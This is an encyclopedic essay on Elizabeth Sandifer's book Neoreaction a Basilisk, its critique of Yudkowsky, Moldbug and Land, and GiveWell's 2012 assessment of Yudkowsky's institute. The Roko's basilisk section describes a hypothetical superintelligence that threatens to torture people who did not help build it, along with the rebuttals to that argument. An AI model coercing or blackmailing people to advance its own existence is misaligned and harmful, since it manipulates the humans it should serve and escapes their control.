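# Elizabeth Sandifer's Critique of LessWrong in Neoreaction a Basilisk

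## Elizabeth Sandifer, Eruditorum Press and the people the book discusses

Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017) is a collection of seven essays on and around the alt-right, the loose far-right movement that grew up online in the United States in the 2010s. The long title essay discusses three internet writers. Two of them, Curtis Yarvin (who blogged as "Mencius Moldbug") and Nick Land, are the main theorists of neoreaction, a movement that opposes democracy and equality. The third is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence and founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. Sandifer acknowledges in the introduction that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary, and says she includes him because he has "a variety of interesting links to the topic".

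People have argued about those links ever since. Members of the community around Yudkowsky's writing, known as rationalists but unrelated to the philosophical school, dispute the book's portrait of him and the idea that LessWrong helped neoreaction grow.

### From Doctor Who to the far right

Sandifer is a critic of popular culture with a doctorate in media studies, according to StoryBundle's *The Best of TARDIS Eruditorum*. She wrote TARDIS Eruditorum, a long series of essays on the British television programme Doctor Who. In her author's note to *We're not cancelled; these are just our Wilderness Years* (2020), she calls it a history of Britain told through "a ropey sci-fi series". She also writes Last War in Albion, about the comics writers Alan Moore and Grant Morrison and the "magical war" between them. She created Eruditorum Press, the site that publishes this work, her books and the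 writing of colleagues such as Jack Graham. Readers pay for it directly. When TARDIS Eruditorum was ending, Eruditorum Press' *Saturday Waffling* (2015) put their pledges at $279 per post.

Sandifer's career had not involved AI research or political science, and she is open about this. The announcement of her 2022 talk at NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge describes the book as the work of "a failed humanities academic turned blogger".

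Sandifer came to the far right as a subject through science fiction. In 2015 two organised groups of voters took over the nominations for the Hugo Awards, one of the genre's leading prizes. Anyone who buys a membership in that year's World Science Fiction Convention can nominate. Brad Torgersen promoted one list of candidates, the Sad Puppies, and Theodore Beale, a far-right writer who uses the pen name Vox Day, promoted the other, the Rabid Puppies. By Sandifer's count in *The Day Fandom Ended* (2015), 87% of Beale's candidates reached the ballot and made up 68% of the nominations on it.

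She followed this with a long essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Their Weapons* (2015), which later became the title piece of a book. According to Black Gate's (2015) summary, Sandifer argued that Beale's politics deserved more attention than the Sad Puppies, the focus of most coverage, because his list had largely decided the outcome. She examined his politics at length, with one section on fascism and another that criticized several of the nominated stories in detail. She wrote for left-leaning readers of science fiction and told Beale's admirers that the essay was "not an attempt to argue with them". *Neoreaction a Basilisk* has much the same audience. Eruditorum Press' launch post describes it as a book about what the left should do in the face of "literally apocalyptic defeats".

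The immediate prompt for *Neoreaction a Basilisk* was Park MacDougald's essay *The Darkness Before the Right*, which the online magazine The Awl published in September 2015. Boing Boing's *Forget the Tea Party* (2015) recommended it at the end of that month. MacDougald thought that journalists had paid so much attention to Moldbug that they had missed the more interesting figure, Nick Land. Sandifer read the essay after the comics writer Kieron Gillen linked to it on Twitter, and in her acknowledgments she credits it with introducing her to Land and giving her "a major push" towards writing.

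### Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land

Eliezer Yudkowsky's central idea is that people must work out how to give an AI safe goals before anyone builds one more intelligent than they are. He used the name "Friendly AI" for a superintelligent system that people could trust to act on its own. He proposed that its goal should be humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer, rather than what they want now. He founded LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of the blog Overcoming Bias, and the forum's users discussed AI alongside probability, ethics and the theory of rational choice. He also wrote a long Harry Potter novel online, which is why Sandifer, in her blurb for the NYU talk, calls him "a Harry Potter fanfic writer turned AI cult leader", though "cult leader" is her own judgment.

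Curtis Yarvin, a programmer, blogged as Mencius Moldbug from 2007 to 2014 and published more than a million words there. MacDougald calls him the nearest thing neoreaction has to a founder. His central idea is "the Cathedral", his name for the media, the universities and the civil service seen as one body. He argues that the Cathedral decides which opinions are acceptable, so voters choose only among options it has already approved. He proposed giving up on elections and running the state as a company, whose inhabitants could leave but could not vote out the chief executive.

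Nick Land is a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until the late 1990s and later moved to Shanghai. He sees capitalism as a process that nobody controls. A firm that declines to build a better machine loses to one that does. Better machines help people build even better ones, and the process speeds up until artificial intelligence leaves human beings behind. Land does not want to stop this. He also thinks Yudkowsky's kind of project is hopeless because, as MacDougald reports his argument, evolution "programmed" human beings with drives they regularly defy, and human programmers would hardly do better with a mind far above their own. Land's long essay *The Dark Enlightenment*, which gave neoreaction its other name, took up Moldbug's case against democracy. He also redefined the Cathedral as the sum of all political efforts to hold capitalism back.

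In an excerpt that Eruditorum Press ran in April 2016, Sandifer describes Moldbug as a utopian and Land as a pessimist who finds Moldbug useful. MacDougald sorts neoreactionaries into religious traditionalists, white nationalists and "techno-commercialists". All three groups reject democracy, egalitarianism and the belief in progress, and their members often believe that heredity fixes people's place in society. In 2015 the movement existed mostly on blogs. By April 2017 the philosopher Yuk Hui had written about it in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, for the art journal e-flux. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025), he argued that the election of November 2024 had let neoreactionaries into the White House through Vice President J. D. Vance.

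The same excerpt distinguishes Yudkowsky from Moldbug and Land, though not very clearly. Sandifer counts Land as one of the two poles of neoreaction "proper" and places Yudkowsky outside it, as the representative of a "broader Rationalist movement". "Broader" could mean that neoreaction is part of rationalism, or only that rationalism is the larger movement.

### Roko's basilisk

The basilisk of the title is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in July 2010. It combines Yudkowsky's hopes for AI with his theory of rational choice. The Alignment Forum has the fullest account of it. That site is part of the rationalist community and favors its side in the quarrel, but the article quotes the original posts at length.

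Roko began with the AI that Yudkowsky hoped for, a superintelligence that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Because such an AI would do an enormous amount of good, it would want people to have built it as early as possible and would have a reason to favour anything that made them hurry.

By the time the AI exists, the people of 2010 have already made their choices. To get around this, Roko turned to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in decision theory. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two ordinary rational players both defect and get $1 each.

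Suppose, though, that a player faces an exact copy of herself. The copy will choose whatever she chooses, so they get $10 each if she cooperates and $1 each if she defects. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, she should still defect because her choice does not cause the copy's. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which implies that she should cooperate. Under this theory, a player should take into account that another player can predict her decision or is using the same reasoning, even when neither can affect the other.

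The two players don't have to live at the same time. If Alice lives before Bob and knows exactly how he will reason, she knows that he will reward her for leaving him money and punish her for failing to. His threat gives her a reason to pay even before he exists.

Roko put the future AI in Bob's place and the readers of LessWrong in Alice's. He wrote that the AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Later versions of the story usually make the punishment torture and the offence a failure to help build the AI. People who had never considered the matter would be safe, since a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't know about it. The people most at risk would be those who had followed the argument, so Roko had put his readers at risk by posting it. This is why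 the idea is called a basilisk, a word that commonly refers to the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" had already used the word for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

Many readers have noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because belief is a small sacrifice and hell lasts forever. Let *c* be what a person loses by helping the AI, *H* the harm of the punishment, and *p* the probability that the AI will exist and carry out its threat. Someone who simply compares expected losses should help whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, which can be true even for a tiny *p* if *H* is large enough. The basilisk also shares a weakness of the wager, because the same reasoning works equally well for rival gods. LessWrong users accordingly imagined a second superintelligence whose purpose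 was to prevent the first.

Roko posted this as an objection to Yudkowsky's ideas, not to recruit anyone. He argued that nobody should build an AI to carry out humanity's deepest wishes if it would blackmail the people who had hoped for it. Retellings often omit his purpose. Editors at RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong that was for years the main source on the affair, mistook the argument for a defence of Yudkowsky's programme.

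The argument has serious gaps, and commenters on LessWrong immediately pointed out the largest. Once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did in 2010 uses resources and gains it nothing, so it has no reason to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky added that no human knows enough about a future AI's reasoning to be in Alice's position. He also argued that a sensible Alice would make it her policy never to give in to blackmail, so Bob would gain nothing by trying it.

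Yudkowsky reacted much less calmly at the time. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute was having nightmares about the idea. In an angry comment, partly in capital letters, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and said he was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He then deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from LessWrong. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, but had feared that some variant might work. The ban lasted about five years and made the basilisk famous. People still dispute how many LessWrong users ever believed in it.

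### The making of the book

Sandifer wrote the title essay quickly, in late-night sessions that she remembers as candlelit. She sent it in instalments of about 2,000 words to David Gerard, as Eruditorum Press (2016) explained when the two recorded a podcast about the book. Gerard was a LessWrong commenter turned critic, and a Wikipedia editor who later figured in disputes over Wikipedia's coverage of rationalists. His announcement of the Kickstarter mentions six months of researching, editing and copyediting, which puts the start of his work around November 2015, soon after MacDougald's essay came out. Sandifer thanks him for pointing her to the sources she needed, so she approached LessWrong through someone who already had a low opinion of it. Gerard had no comparable knowledge of neoreaction, and wrote under the podcast that "life is too short to read Moldbug."

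The book's Kickstarter campaign opened at the start of May 2016. It raised about $1,500 in its first twelve hours and $3,000 in its first eighteen. On the last day, Eruditorum Press' *The Last Neoreaction a Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read For a While* put the total at over $13,000 and said the campaign had drawn more backers than any of Sandifer's earlier ones. The book's acknowledgments give the number of backers as 708.

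At this stage the book consisted only of the title essay, which Sandifer finished that May. Backers could get it as an ebook or in one of two print editions. She had assembled the pages with tape, and the Color Edition reproduced them closely enough to show it, according to Eruditorum Press' preview of that edition (2016). For the Conspiracy Zine Edition, she ran the pages through a photocopier several times to make them look worn. The title imitates those of William Blake's illuminated books, and the cover of both print editions borrowed the giant snake from one of his title pages. A backer who blogs as owlectomy (2016) had the ebook by mid-July and called it "a book of philosophy-as-horror".

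The other essays began as rewards for reaching funding targets. Eruditorum Press promised that every backer would get an ebook of the extra pieces at $11,000, and that Sandifer would add one on feminists hostile to transgender women at $12,000. Some of the essays were little more than titles when she offered them. She admitted she had "not thought too much about" the lizard-people essay and sketched some ideas for it only because the campaign had passed $9,000.

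The full collection, subtitled *Essays on and Around the Alt-Right*, followed at the end of 2017, with an introduction dated 26 November. Barnes & Noble lists a 416-page paperback from March 2018. Donald Trump had won the presidency in the meantime. Sandifer writes in the introduction that the book was fun when she started it, but that events had since made it less fun and "somewhat more important".

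Besides the title essay, the collection contains "The Blind All-Seeing Eye of Gamergate", on the online harassment campaign; "Theses on a President", on Trump; "No Law for the Lions and Many Laws for the Oxen is Liberty", written with Jack Graham, on the Austrian School of economics; "Lizard People, Dear Reader", on the conspiracy theorist David Icke; "My Vagina is Haunted", on feminists who reject transgender women; and "Zero to Zero", on the investor Peter Thiel. Only the title essay is mainly about Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land. "Zero to Zero" returns to Yudkowsky and Moldbug through Thiel, whom Sandifer calls "the moneyman" behind both.

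## What the title essay argues

Sandifer opens the title essay with "Let us assume that we are fucked" (quoted in James Blanchard's 2019 Goodreads review). She does not try to prove this. Another Goodreads reviewer, Artur Nowrot (2017), takes the threats she has in mind to be a reactionary backlash and a climate crisis that could end in extinction. If the present order is ending, there is some reason to read Moldbug, Land and Yudkowsky, whatever one thinks of their politics, because they have spent years writing about its end.

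Sandifer did not intend a point-by-point rebuttal of the three. In a May 2016 Eruditorum Press post, *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, she wrote that comprehensive refutations of rationalism and neoreaction already existed. She planned to summarize many of the arguments and add some new ones as part of "a grander and more oblique design". She said she needed Yudkowsky in the book because she wanted "someone who wasn't evil". The book's blurb calls it "theoretical philosophy", and Alex Sarll's 2016 Goodreads review quotes another description, "a horror novel written in the form of a lengthy Internet comment".

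Sandifer uses epigraphs, one of them a They Might Be Giants lyric, to divide the essay into what she calls seven "quasi-chapters", and she moves between subjects by association. The last excerpt she published moves from white nationalism to Alan Turing by way of Frantz Fanon and decision theory. A work like this can succeed without proving much, but she also makes definite claims about what Moldbug, Land and Yudkowsky think, and readers can check those.

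### What a basilisk is

Sandifer uses Roko's basilisk as a model for a more general pattern, in which a writer builds a system of thought, its logic leads to a conclusion the writer cannot bear, and the writer looks away. The plainest statement of the idea is in a StoryGraph review by a reader, Nickjagged, who describes basilisks as ideas that "live in the cracks" of a philosophy and doom its utopia from the start. In the excerpts, Sandifer more often writes of "monsters" or "monstrous offspring". The second phrase alludes to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who said he read earlier philosophers to give them monstrous children that were still recognizably theirs.

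She compares the method to hacking. In the third excerpt on Eruditorum Press, she describes it as infiltrating someone's thought so that "their own methods and systems are used against them". Moldbug had tried this on the biologist Richard Dawkins, in a series called "How Dawkins Got Pwned" ("pwned" is gamers' and hackers' slang for "utterly defeated"). He borrowed Dawkins' idea of memes, units of culture that spread like genes, and tried to work out what a perfectly parasitic set of memes would look like. He called the result "a formula for total world domination". Sandifer replies that he ended up designing the Cathedral with the tools he had meant to use against it.

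Sandifer also attacks Moldbug's premise that when two sets of memes conflict, at least one must be diseased. He reasons that a healthy meme is true by definition and that truths cannot conflict. She answers that health is rarely so clear-cut, citing chemotherapy, a poison that doctors give patients to make them better. This is a good objection, but she is less convincing when she laughs at Moldbug for thinking that asceticism helps a belief spread because it marks high status. Many religions have honoured people who gave up comforts, and some of those people attracted large followings.

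The pattern should fit Yudkowsky best, since Roko built the original basilisk from his ideas. But the basilisk is a monster of Yudkowsky's system only if it follows from the system's premises. LessWrong's commenters immediately objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat, which suggests that it doesn't follow. Sandifer accepted in May 2016 that Yudkowsky does not believe in the basilisk and that it never frightened a huge number of people. The remaining evidence is Yudkowsky's alarm at Roko's post, which shows that the idea disturbed him but is weak evidence that his system implies it.

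The fourth excerpt begins just after Sandifer has revealed Moldbug's "most fundamental and inescapable philosophical monster". Judging by the paragraph that follows, the monster is the possibility that language itself is a tool of the Cathedral. Moldbug believes that some ways of ordering society are intrinsically right, and he needs words to explain why. If the Cathedral has shaped all the words, his case for order is also its product. This would trouble almost anyone who thinks that powerful institutions control what people can think, including Marxists who say the same of capitalist ideology, so Sandifer needs to explain why it is a bigger problem for Moldbug.

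Her reason seems to be that Moldbug leaves himself no position to fall back on. In his view, people either support order, and with it the legitimacy of authority, or are evil and chaotic dissenters. Sandifer finds the same structure in *Paradise Lost*, where Milton's creatures must submit to God or sin by separating themselves from him. She thinks such choices are easy to attack because a critic can look for a third option, take the side the author condemned, or show that the choice was never real. With Moldbug, she is happy to take the condemned side. She told Current Affairs in *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022) that many of the people he dismisses as freaks, including William Blake, are her role models.

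### Moldbug as a failed Marxist

Sandifer's best-known claim about Moldbug is that he is a failed Marxist "in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star", a body with too little mass to start nuclear fusion. In the Current Affairs interview, she credited the phrase to Jack Graham.

Sandifer begins with Moldbug's questions about the Cathedral, which are much like Marx's questions about who really holds power in a society that calls itself free and why everyone else accepts the rulers' ideas as common sense. In the first excerpt, she says that each of Moldbug's arguments about how the Cathedral suppresses a better alternative has an obvious Marxist counterpart, in which the alternative is the dictatorship of the proletariat. He makes many of the same initial observations as Marx, but a few steps later he generalizes too broadly or misses an obvious possibility, and the argument fizzles out.

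In her 2022 Current Affairs interview, Sandifer pointed out that Moldbug leaves finance out of the Cathedral. Her example was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which was then under way. Musk's wealth, rather than any professor, newspaper or government office, was about to give him control of one of the main places where people discuss politics.

Sandifer then points out how rarely Moldbug mentions Marx. Her search of his blog found the name 113 times in more than a million words, compared with 469 times for Hitler. The 113 include uses of "Marxism" as a general insult, and none of the passages discusses Marx's thought at length. Because she considers Marx the biggest villain in Moldbug's system, she interprets this omission as a confrontation that Moldbug kept putting off.

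The last piece of evidence is "Technology, communism, and the Brown Scare", an essay from near the end of the blog. In it, Moldbug announced that "America is a communist country". He said this had countless interpretations, all of them true except those invented as idiotic straw men. He went through several, but never considered whether Americans run their country on Marx's principles, and none of the 113 mentions of Marx is in that essay.

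The word count is the weakest part of this argument. In a million words, 113 mentions is about one every 9,000 words, which sounds low, but Sandifer offers no other theorist for comparison. Hitler is a poor comparison because anyone who argues for dictatorship has to discuss him. Jonathan Ratcliffe's *Rebooting the Leviathan*, a peer-reviewed essay in the online journal of *boundary 2*, supplies better ones. Ratcliffe knows of only one place where Moldbug mentions the sociologist Max Weber, whose work on Protestantism and capitalism bears directly on Moldbug's claim that progressives are secularized Calvinists. Moldbug also says almost nothing about Thomas Hobbes, the English theorist of absolute rule. By comparison, 113 mentions is a lot. Moldbug may simply have ignored most of the thinkers an academic would expect him to discuss.

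Sandifer allows that Moldbug's silence on Marx could be contempt, which would explain why he uses "Marxism" as an insult. She answers only that the confrontation was still waiting to happen. Ratcliffe suggests a better explanation, though he doesn't direct it against her. Moldbug regarded Marxism as an early phase of progressivism, and thought that American liberals, in their pursuit of equality, were more communist than the Soviet Union. On that view, the real enemy is the Protestant tradition behind progressivism, and Marx is one of its minor products. Moldbug would have had no more reason to refute *Capital* than any other progressive book.

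This does not excuse the essay on communism. Moldbug promises that every sensible reading of "America is a communist country" is true, so he should at least explain why the most literal reading is a straw man. A commenter on Sandifer's May 2016 post offered the sort of evidence he had left out, which was that *The Communist Manifesto* ranked third in a database of the books American colleges assign most often. Another commenter replied that the *Manifesto* is short and easy to fit into a course, and that *Capital*, the book Marxists care about, ranked much lower (it was 44th).

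Leaving out money is a more serious problem for Moldbug's theory than leaving out Marx. Land seems to have noticed it. His summary of the Cathedral in *The Dark Enlightenment* begins with capitalists who pay for political favours, and Sandifer says that he was "prettifying Moldbug" by adding a concern with material interests that the original lacked. But she goes too far when she says that the power of money never occurs to Moldbug. As Ratcliffe describes it, Moldbug divides the American elite into progressive intellectuals, whom he calls Brahmins, and practical businessmen, and wishes the businessmen were in charge. He had thought about business and decided that it did not rule, though Musk's purchase is good evidence against that judgment.

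The word "failed" also implies that Marx was right. Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, two Italian theorists of the early twentieth century, asked which minority rules behind democratic forms and concluded that some minority always will. A reader who prefers their answer could agree with everything Sandifer says about Moldbug's questions and still see no reason why he should have ended up near Marx.

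Some of this also appears in academic writing. Ratcliffe writes that Sandifer "astutely notes" Moldbug's inability to take Marxism seriously as a living opponent, and attributes this to Moldbug's acceptance of the neoliberal slogan that there is no alternative. In the same essay, Ratcliffe calls Moldbug "a kind of political basilisk", an idea that people cannot unthink. The unwelcome idea is that Moldbug may be a kind of liberal, and that his corporate state is what progressive technology companies would build if nobody stopped them. According to Telos Press, Courtney Hodrick also treats Moldbug as a liberal in a 2022 article in *Telos*, but using the German jurist Carl Schmitt's definition of liberalism.

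### Land and the right to leave

Sandifer thinks Land had already reached a similar conclusion and welcomed it. Moldbug presents his monarchy as the fulfilment of libertarianism, a philosophy of individual freedom. In Sandifer's account, Land takes this as a sign that liberals are secretly neoreactionaries and Moldbug is the first to admit it, rather than a sign that Moldbug is secretly a liberal.

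Liberals have traditionally valued negative liberty, or freedom from interference. Land finds in Moldbug a version reduced to the freedom to refuse. A person who dislikes one state may leave for another, but has no further claim on either. Sandifer calls this "the right to pick whatever bit of the threat comes after 'or you can'". A robber who says "your money or your life" gives his victim this kind of choice.

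*The Dark Enlightenment* supports her on this. Its first part, titled "Neo-reactionaries head for the exit", starts with libertarians who had given up on elections, and Land quotes Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." This is good evidence of what Land thinks but much weaker evidence about liberalism, because many liberals regard the vote as one of the freedoms they are defending. The right of exit also depends on having somewhere to go and the means to get there. Ratcliffe doubts that anyone has that right in practice, since existing states and corporations have left people "locked in the same room together".

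Land himself did leave, and preferred Shanghai to Warwick. Sandifer thinks his sympathy for other neoreactionaries is tactical. In *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, an Eruditorum Press extract from near the middle of the book, she says he watches them as if they were in a petri dish. He describes poor white southerners as a force that will break American society apart, and writes fondly of East Asian cities where women can walk safely at night. In her reading, Land expects the collapse and values Moldbug for hastening it.

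Nobody is sure whether Land is serious, a difficulty Sandifer discusses at length. His career at Warwick consisted largely of subversive readings of other people's texts, and she thinks that joining the far right as deadpan performance art is exactly the sort of thing he would do. She also notes that he uses the first person only once in *The Dark Enlightenment* and never says outright that Moldbug is right. This fits her view that the alliance is tactical, but it would fit a sincere convert with an impersonal style just as well.

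Land is also the hardest of the three to fit to the idea of a basilisk, because he goes looking for horrors. Sandifer tests him with the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops life from spreading visibly through the universe. Land thinks humanity can either fall back on tribal loyalty and guns, dying out slowly as the planet's resources run short, or speed capitalism up until it turns people into something inhuman that might survive. Sandifer admits that the usual tricks for escaping a forced choice don't work here, because Land has anticipated them. He already agrees that the second option is monstrous, so pointing this out is no objection.

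Sandifer instead finds a moment in Land's life when he flinched. His philosophy had always aimed at the destruction of the self, and at the end of his time at Warwick he had a breakdown, which he later wrote about. Sandifer suggests that he had found the end he was looking for and declined it. Afterwards he took up "Gnon", short for "Nature or Nature's God", his name for reality regardless of what anyone believes about it. A commenter under the excerpt disagreed because Land still seemed to want capital to consume the earth and humanity. The objection is reasonable, since a man can recover from a breakdown without changing his mind about where history is going, and the episode is more a fact about Land's life than a flaw in his system.

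### Horror, invasion and Fanon

If Land cannot be beaten by showing him something frightening, Sandifer needs writers who have gone further than he has, and she finds them in horror philosophy. Eruditorum Press' *Comics Reviews (April 20th, 2016)* (2016) calls Eugene Thacker "a significant figure" in the book. Thacker, an American philosopher, proposed reading works of philosophy as if they were horror stories. In the extract from the middle of the book, Sandifer explains that such a story needs a thinker who flees from something by repeatedly saying "no" and in the end meets something to which the only answer is "yes". She complains that neoreactionaries rush to the most dramatic "no" available, which makes for dull horror.

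The most fundamental rejection comes from the American horror writer Thomas Ligotti, who argues in *The Conspiracy Against the Human Race* that consciousness was a terrible accident and that people would be better off without it. In a 2017 Goodreads review, Kit Power describes Sandifer as setting Ligotti against Land, and writes that Ligotti's nihilism "threatens to overwhelm not just Land, but everything else, too". It could threaten Land's position because Land gives up on humanity but still has hopes for intelligence, and if Ligotti is right, greater intelligence would only make the disaster worse.

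Sandifer then turns to what white nationalists fear, which the fifth excerpt covers in detail. She argues that being white mostly means not being seen by others as black, Hispanic or anything else. People who define themselves this way have little identity beyond the boundary between themselves and others, so they dread invasion. She proposes giving up that dread and imagining what sort of people might exist on the other side.

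Sandifer says, on shaky historical grounds, that European culture is unique in never having been taken over by another. Commenters brought up the Mongols in Russia, the Moors in Spain and the Ottomans, and Sarll added that the same might be true of Bhutan. Her claim holds only if "Europe" means something like the western colonial powers of the last few centuries. That is probably enough for her purpose, since she is describing a myth that white nationalists believe about themselves.

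Sandifer turns to Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique, for an identity that has already lived through invasion. In *Black Skin, White Masks*, Fanon wrote that the black man "has two dimensions", one among other black people and one that he performs for white people. Sandifer calls this dual consciousness and connects it with W. E. B. Du Bois' earlier idea of always seeing oneself through others' eyes. She recognizes that for both men it came from oppression, but asks whether a better version is possible and offers Yudkowsky as a surprising example.

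Sandifer's argument uses Newcomb's problem, in which a being that is very good at predicting people offers someone two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The contents are fixed before the person chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet people who take both generally leave with $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box generally leave with $1,000,000.

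Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking one box. The theory treats the being's prediction and the person's choice as two runs of the same computation, so a person should choose as if deciding the result of both. Sandifer concludes that anyone who lives by the theory becomes two people, one who acts and one who watches from outside as the predictor would. She imagines such a person wondering what the predictor thinks of their shoes and their job.

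Sandifer dismisses the puzzle itself too quickly when she writes that the "obvious solution" is that perfect predictors are silly, because the predictor need not be anywhere near perfect. If it predicts either choice correctly with probability *q*, one-boxers get $1,000,000 × *q* on average and two-boxers get $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*). One-boxers do better whenever *q* is above 0.5005. The theory also gives nobody a reason to consult a predictor about shoes, because it matters only where somebody's behaviour depends on a prediction.

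The comparison is more interesting as a description of a state of mind, though perhaps less attractive than Sandifer hoped. One commenter wrote that watching oneself from outside described life with avoidant personality disorder well, and was horrified that anyone would deliberately cultivate that state.

### Empathy and imagination

The fifth excerpt ends as Sandifer reaches Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. She has just argued that dual consciousness depends on constantly predicting how someone else will respond. That is close to a description of empathy, which several reviewers say is the essay's eventual conclusion. This section has to rely on their accounts for the last part of the argument.

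Owlectomy reads Sandifer as arguing that rationality "needs empathy and imagination" to escape a narrow picture of the world, and that anyone who goes beyond what logic can settle has to accept uncertainty. Blake is the obvious writer to support this argument. The StoryGraph reviewer brnineworms mentions a discussion of *The Book of Urizen*, the poem in which Blake's figure of reason measures and divides the world and ends up trapped in what he has made. Sarll says that Sandifer treats Blake's mythology as something people could still take over and extend. Sandifer also brings in an essay on social sadism by China Miéville, a British fantasy novelist and Marxist. Social sadism is the cruelty that a society permits or enjoys, and empathy would be its opposite.

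The fullest reconstruction of the essay's argument is in a Goodreads review from February 2018, whose writer admits to losing track during some thirty pages on Blake. On this reading, Moldbug, Land and Yudkowsky all fear infection by something alien and the collapse of familiar categories. They want a strange future, but only one they can control. Nobody will control it, so people who can let others change them will cope better, though perhaps still not well enough. Nickjagged puts the same idea in terms of monsters, saying that if fascists cannot look at them without flinching, the best defence may be to become one.

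This connects the parts of the essay, since Moldbug cannot tolerate disorder, white nationalists cannot tolerate invasion, and empathy means letting another person's point of view in. But it may not answer the opening assumption. Empathy might help people treat each other decently during a catastrophe, but none of these reviewers reports an argument that it would prevent one. Sandifer did not promise that it would, and wrote in May 2016 that the book offered nothing anyone might mistake for hope, although Nowrot found "a glimmer of grim hope" in the finished collection.

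It also fits poorly with her tone. At the end of the book she writes that alt-right thinkers are "stupid, stupid, stupid", and in 2022 she told Current Affairs that she stood by every word. In the same interview she said she had paid Moldbug's work as much intellectual respect as she could "before I took it out back and shot it".

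## Whether the book is fair to Yudkowsky

Sandifer defended her treatment of Yudkowsky before most people could read the book. While the Kickstarter was running, a blogger called nydwracu accused her of slandering Yudkowsky and the rationalists by linking them to neoreaction, a concern Yudkowsky had also raised. She replied in a May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, which contains her bluntest charges against Yudkowsky and her biggest concessions.

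Sandifer wrote that Yudkowsky explicitly rejects neoreaction and is hostile to its most noxious beliefs. She apologized for anything she had written that suggested otherwise, and offered to edit it if she could. She accepted that he does not believe in the basilisk. She called him "one of the good guys", like Ned Stark, the honourable lord who is beheaded in *Game of Thrones*.

Her main charge is that he is a "crackpot", though she says she likes crackpots and groups him with Doctor Who and Alan Moore. Some of her evidence, such as the titles of his novels, is only teasing. More seriously, she says that he has "literally no significant accomplishments" in artificial intelligence and is "basically the leader" of a cult. She adds that a "major charity watchdog" found that donating to his institute would probably harm the institute's mission.

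### The charity evaluation

The watchdog was GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, an essay published on LessWrong, its co-executive director Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend Yudkowsky's organization, then called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In the first of his three main objections, Karnofsky supposed that the institute had designed a superintelligent AI it believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the reasoning. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched it on, because a small mistake about human values or the world would be enough to cause one, and nobody would have tested the theory first.

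Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries the action out. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool, like almost all existing software, and considered this much safer than an agent. He argued that the institute was making the danger worse by encouraging people to plan for agents.

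His last objection was that the institute's work mattered only if AI jumped suddenly to superhuman ability. If progress was gradual, earlier AI systems might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

Sandifer's summary is close to what Karnofsky wrote, but stronger. He said that withholding money was "likely to be better for SI's mission" than donating. He thought the pressure this put on the institute to improve was reason enough to withhold it, even without his worry that the institute's approach increased the risk. But he denied having a tight case that the institute's work had low or negative value, and said its arguments were too vague for anyone to make one. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but the specific arguments were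 Karnofsky's alone. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

The assessment was also four years old when Sandifer cited it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and was later led by Karnofsky, gave MIRI $500,000 later in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and $3.75 million in 2017. The 2012 essay is therefore a poor guide to what he and his colleagues thought of MIRI by the time the full collection came out, though the grants don't refute his objections.

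### Credentials and the charge of a cult

Karnofsky's essay supports Sandifer better on Yudkowsky's lack of accomplishments. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, the series of essays on reasoning that made Yudkowsky known, and had enjoyed them and agreed with nearly everything in them. But he did not think they proved that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than good essays about basketball would prove that their writer could play. He wanted to see commercial successes, prestigious awards or clear innovations, and found few.

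Experts' opinions of Yudkowsky are harder to establish. A commenter under Sandifer's post claimed that real AI researchers "punch walls when MIRI comes up". But in a conversation published by GiveWell (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told AI developers that they "really should listen" to Yudkowsky, although it was annoying to admit he was right. Both reports are second-hand, and neither source is neutral. Sandifer could not settle the matter herself because computer science was, as she admitted, "hella outside my lane".

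Yudkowsky's influence is easier to show. Philosophers who write about whether AI systems would seek power cite a 2008 paper of his alongside work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. But someone who counts only building AI as an accomplishment, and not arguing about it, could still agree with Sandifer.

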